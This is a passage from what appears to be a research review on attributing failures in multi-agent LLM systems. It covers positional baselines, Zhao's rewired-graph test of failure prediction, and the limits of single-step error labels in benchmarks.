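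gain = method's step accuracy − best rule's step accuracy.

The rules do very well on some benchmarks. On failed single-agent retail tasks from τ-bench, always naming the last step as the error is right 96% of the time. Most of these agents gave up, and the labelling convention places the error at the step where they did. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replaying database changes and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. On failures with such an action, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

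The position of the error is less predictable in Who&When. The best simple rule for the generated logs is to always pick the first step, which is right 16% of the time. For the hand-crafted logs, it is to always pick the last step, which is right 12% of the time. The best published methods clearly do better, with 3.2 times the rule's accuracy on the generated logs, so they must use information from the text. GPT-4o alone beat the rule by only 5 points on the hand-crafted logs, which could be chance.

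This correction removes credit for guessing by position, but it doesn't show how much the graph adds, because Claude Opus 5 already beats the first-step rule by 30 points when it reads the raw logs.

### Rewiring the graph

Zhao directly tests whether it matters which steps a graph connects. The test measures how well information from the graph predicts whether a run will fail. It uses six collections of runs by agents that handle customers' requests, fix software or browse the web. All the dependency links in these runs are of the observed grade.

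The baseline predicts failure from the size of a run, meaning its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then adds four measurements of the dependency graph:

- the number of links per step
- the length of the longest chain of links
- the largest share of the run that relies directly on one step
- the largest share of the run on which one step relies

For a fair comparison, Zhao also builds rewired graphs, in which each step keeps the same number of earlier inputs but the steps that supply them are chosen at random. Zhao preregistered the predictions, recording them before seeing the results. The first was that the real graph would predict failure better than the rewired one. The second was that the real graph would beat a simple chain, in which each step depends only on the one before, by more than 0.02 in most collections.

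Each score is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Collection | Run size only | Real links added | Rewired links added | Chain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
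| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| τ²-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Web browsing | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

Neither prediction held. The average difference between the real and rewired graphs was −0.0003, and the real graph's largest lead was 0.011. The real graph beat the chain by more than 0.02 in only two collections. The chain did better in three, although it contains no information about what any step used.

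On SWE-Gym, adding the real links raised the score from 0.663 to 0.804, but adding rewired links raised it slightly more. A method can therefore improve when it is given a graph even if the graph's connections are wrong.

#### What the test can't settle

Zhao calls the negative result narrow, with good reason. Rewiring can't change two of the four measurements (the number of links per step and the largest number of inputs to one step), so only the other two could show a difference.

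The statistical test was also weak. For five of the six collections, Zhao made 25 rewired versions of the data, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/26, or about 0.04. After correction for six comparisons, significance required a *p*-value below about 0.008, which those five collections could not have reached however well the real links did. For the sixth, τ-bench, Zhao made 200 versions, which gave *p* = 0.09 before correction. Still, the measured differences were so small that a more sensitive test might not have changed the practical conclusion.

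Zhao also trained the predictor on five collections and applied it to the sixth. The predictor scored 0.028 higher on average with the real links than with the rewired ones, mostly because of a 0.109 lead on SWE-Gym. When Zhao removed all similar tasks from the training data, that lead became a deficit of 0.036. The advantage may have depended on training with related tasks, though the smaller training set could also have contributed to the change.

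The measured benefit of a graph also depends on the control it is compared with, because a looser control is easier to outperform. In separate tests, two neural networks designed for graphs usually did better with real links than with shuffled ones, but the shuffle kept only the total number of links in each run, not the number of inputs to each step. EDGE's graph of error types also usually did better than a random graph, which is another loose control.

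Most importantly, predicting failure is a different task from finding an error's origin. If the market-report run were rewired so that the Editor drew on the Searcher's report instead of the Writer's draft, the Editor would still have one input and the graph would still have six links. A predictor that uses only such summary measurements might be just as accurate, but a backward search from s6 would reach s1 and miss the Reader's mistake. Zhao's result is a reason for caution about summary measurements of a graph, but it provides little evidence about a method such as DeFA, which follows particular links and reads the steps at both ends.

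Zhao could not run the corresponding test on Who&When because its logs don't show what each step used. In an appendix, Zhao instead ranks the steps of the 126 generated logs by who acted and how work passed between agents, without reading the messages or using dependency links. The labelled step came first in 21.1% of runs, compared with 15.9% when ranking by position, and in the top three in 61.4%, compared with 51.6%.

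The improvement in ranking the right step among the top three held up when Zhao resampled the runs, but the improvement in ranking it first could be due to chance. A more flexible formula that used position alone also did better at ranking the right step first. The record of who acted and when may therefore help an investigator narrow down the suspect steps before anyone works out the dependencies.

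### What a single-step label leaves out

A step score ignores a method's explanation. Suppose three methods examine the market-report run, which has s2 as its label.

| Answer | Explanation | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| s2 | The Analyst passed the figure on, the Checker called it "verified", and the Writer counted two sources | 1 |
| s2 | The Checker found the same figure independently | 1 |
| s4 | The Checker claimed to have verified a figure without opening the report | 0 |

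The second method gets full marks despite misunderstanding the Checker's role, while the third found a real amplifier but gets no marks. Averaging over more runs wouldn't correct these scores, because every label leaves out the same information. The paper on Adaptive Influence Graphs acknowledges that it can't score its links directly, and judges the graph by whether the final answer is right.

The reader's rule in that method suits this kind of scoring because it shifts the blame from the Checker to s2, even though a developer may want to fix the Checker first.

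A single label also allows only one answer where several may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, which scores methods against the judgements of several experts, concludes that language models performed poorly in earlier studies largely because of the benchmarks' limits. That conclusion may be too generous to the models on long runs, where they miss the labelled step by many steps. But experts disagree so often about which step was faulty that a method with 50% accuracy against one consensus label could be more accurate than its score suggests.

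Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of 143 runs in TRAIL, one of the benchmarks EDGE uses, had several labeled errors, with an average of four per run. These labels make it possible to credit a method for finding a second mistake, but they don't show which errors led to others.

CodeTraceBench comes closer to labelling a path. It collects runs of coding agents from four frameworks, and people marked the steps on the causal chain that led to each failure. Wang and colleagues used 208 of its failed runs in their replay study of coding agents. Zhao suggests using it to test whether dependency links help locate errors, since the runs also show which files the agents read and changed. Someone would first have to check that the links recovered from those records match the marked steps.

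A benchmark with such labels could score a method by how many steps on the path it finds and how many other steps it wrongly includes. In the market-report run, where the path contains s2 to s6, that score would penalise a method that left out the Checker. It would not measure amplification, because the Analyst and the Checker would count equally, although only the Checker made the figure look better supported.

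GraphTracer's path labels have a similar limit because each follows a single route. CASPIAN scores the origin and the amplifier separately, but for attacks that spread between agents, not for ordinary mistakes.

Labels for amplification would need to record at least two more facts about each step on the path. The first is what changed there (the error's reach, size or apparent support), which an annotator could find by comparing the step's input with its output. The second is how much difference the change made, which requires a replay, for example one in which the Checker passes on "42 million" without the word "verified". A benchmark built like Who&When Pro would be a good starting point, because the researchers know which error they inserted and already have the software to replay the run. They would need to repeat each comparison many times.
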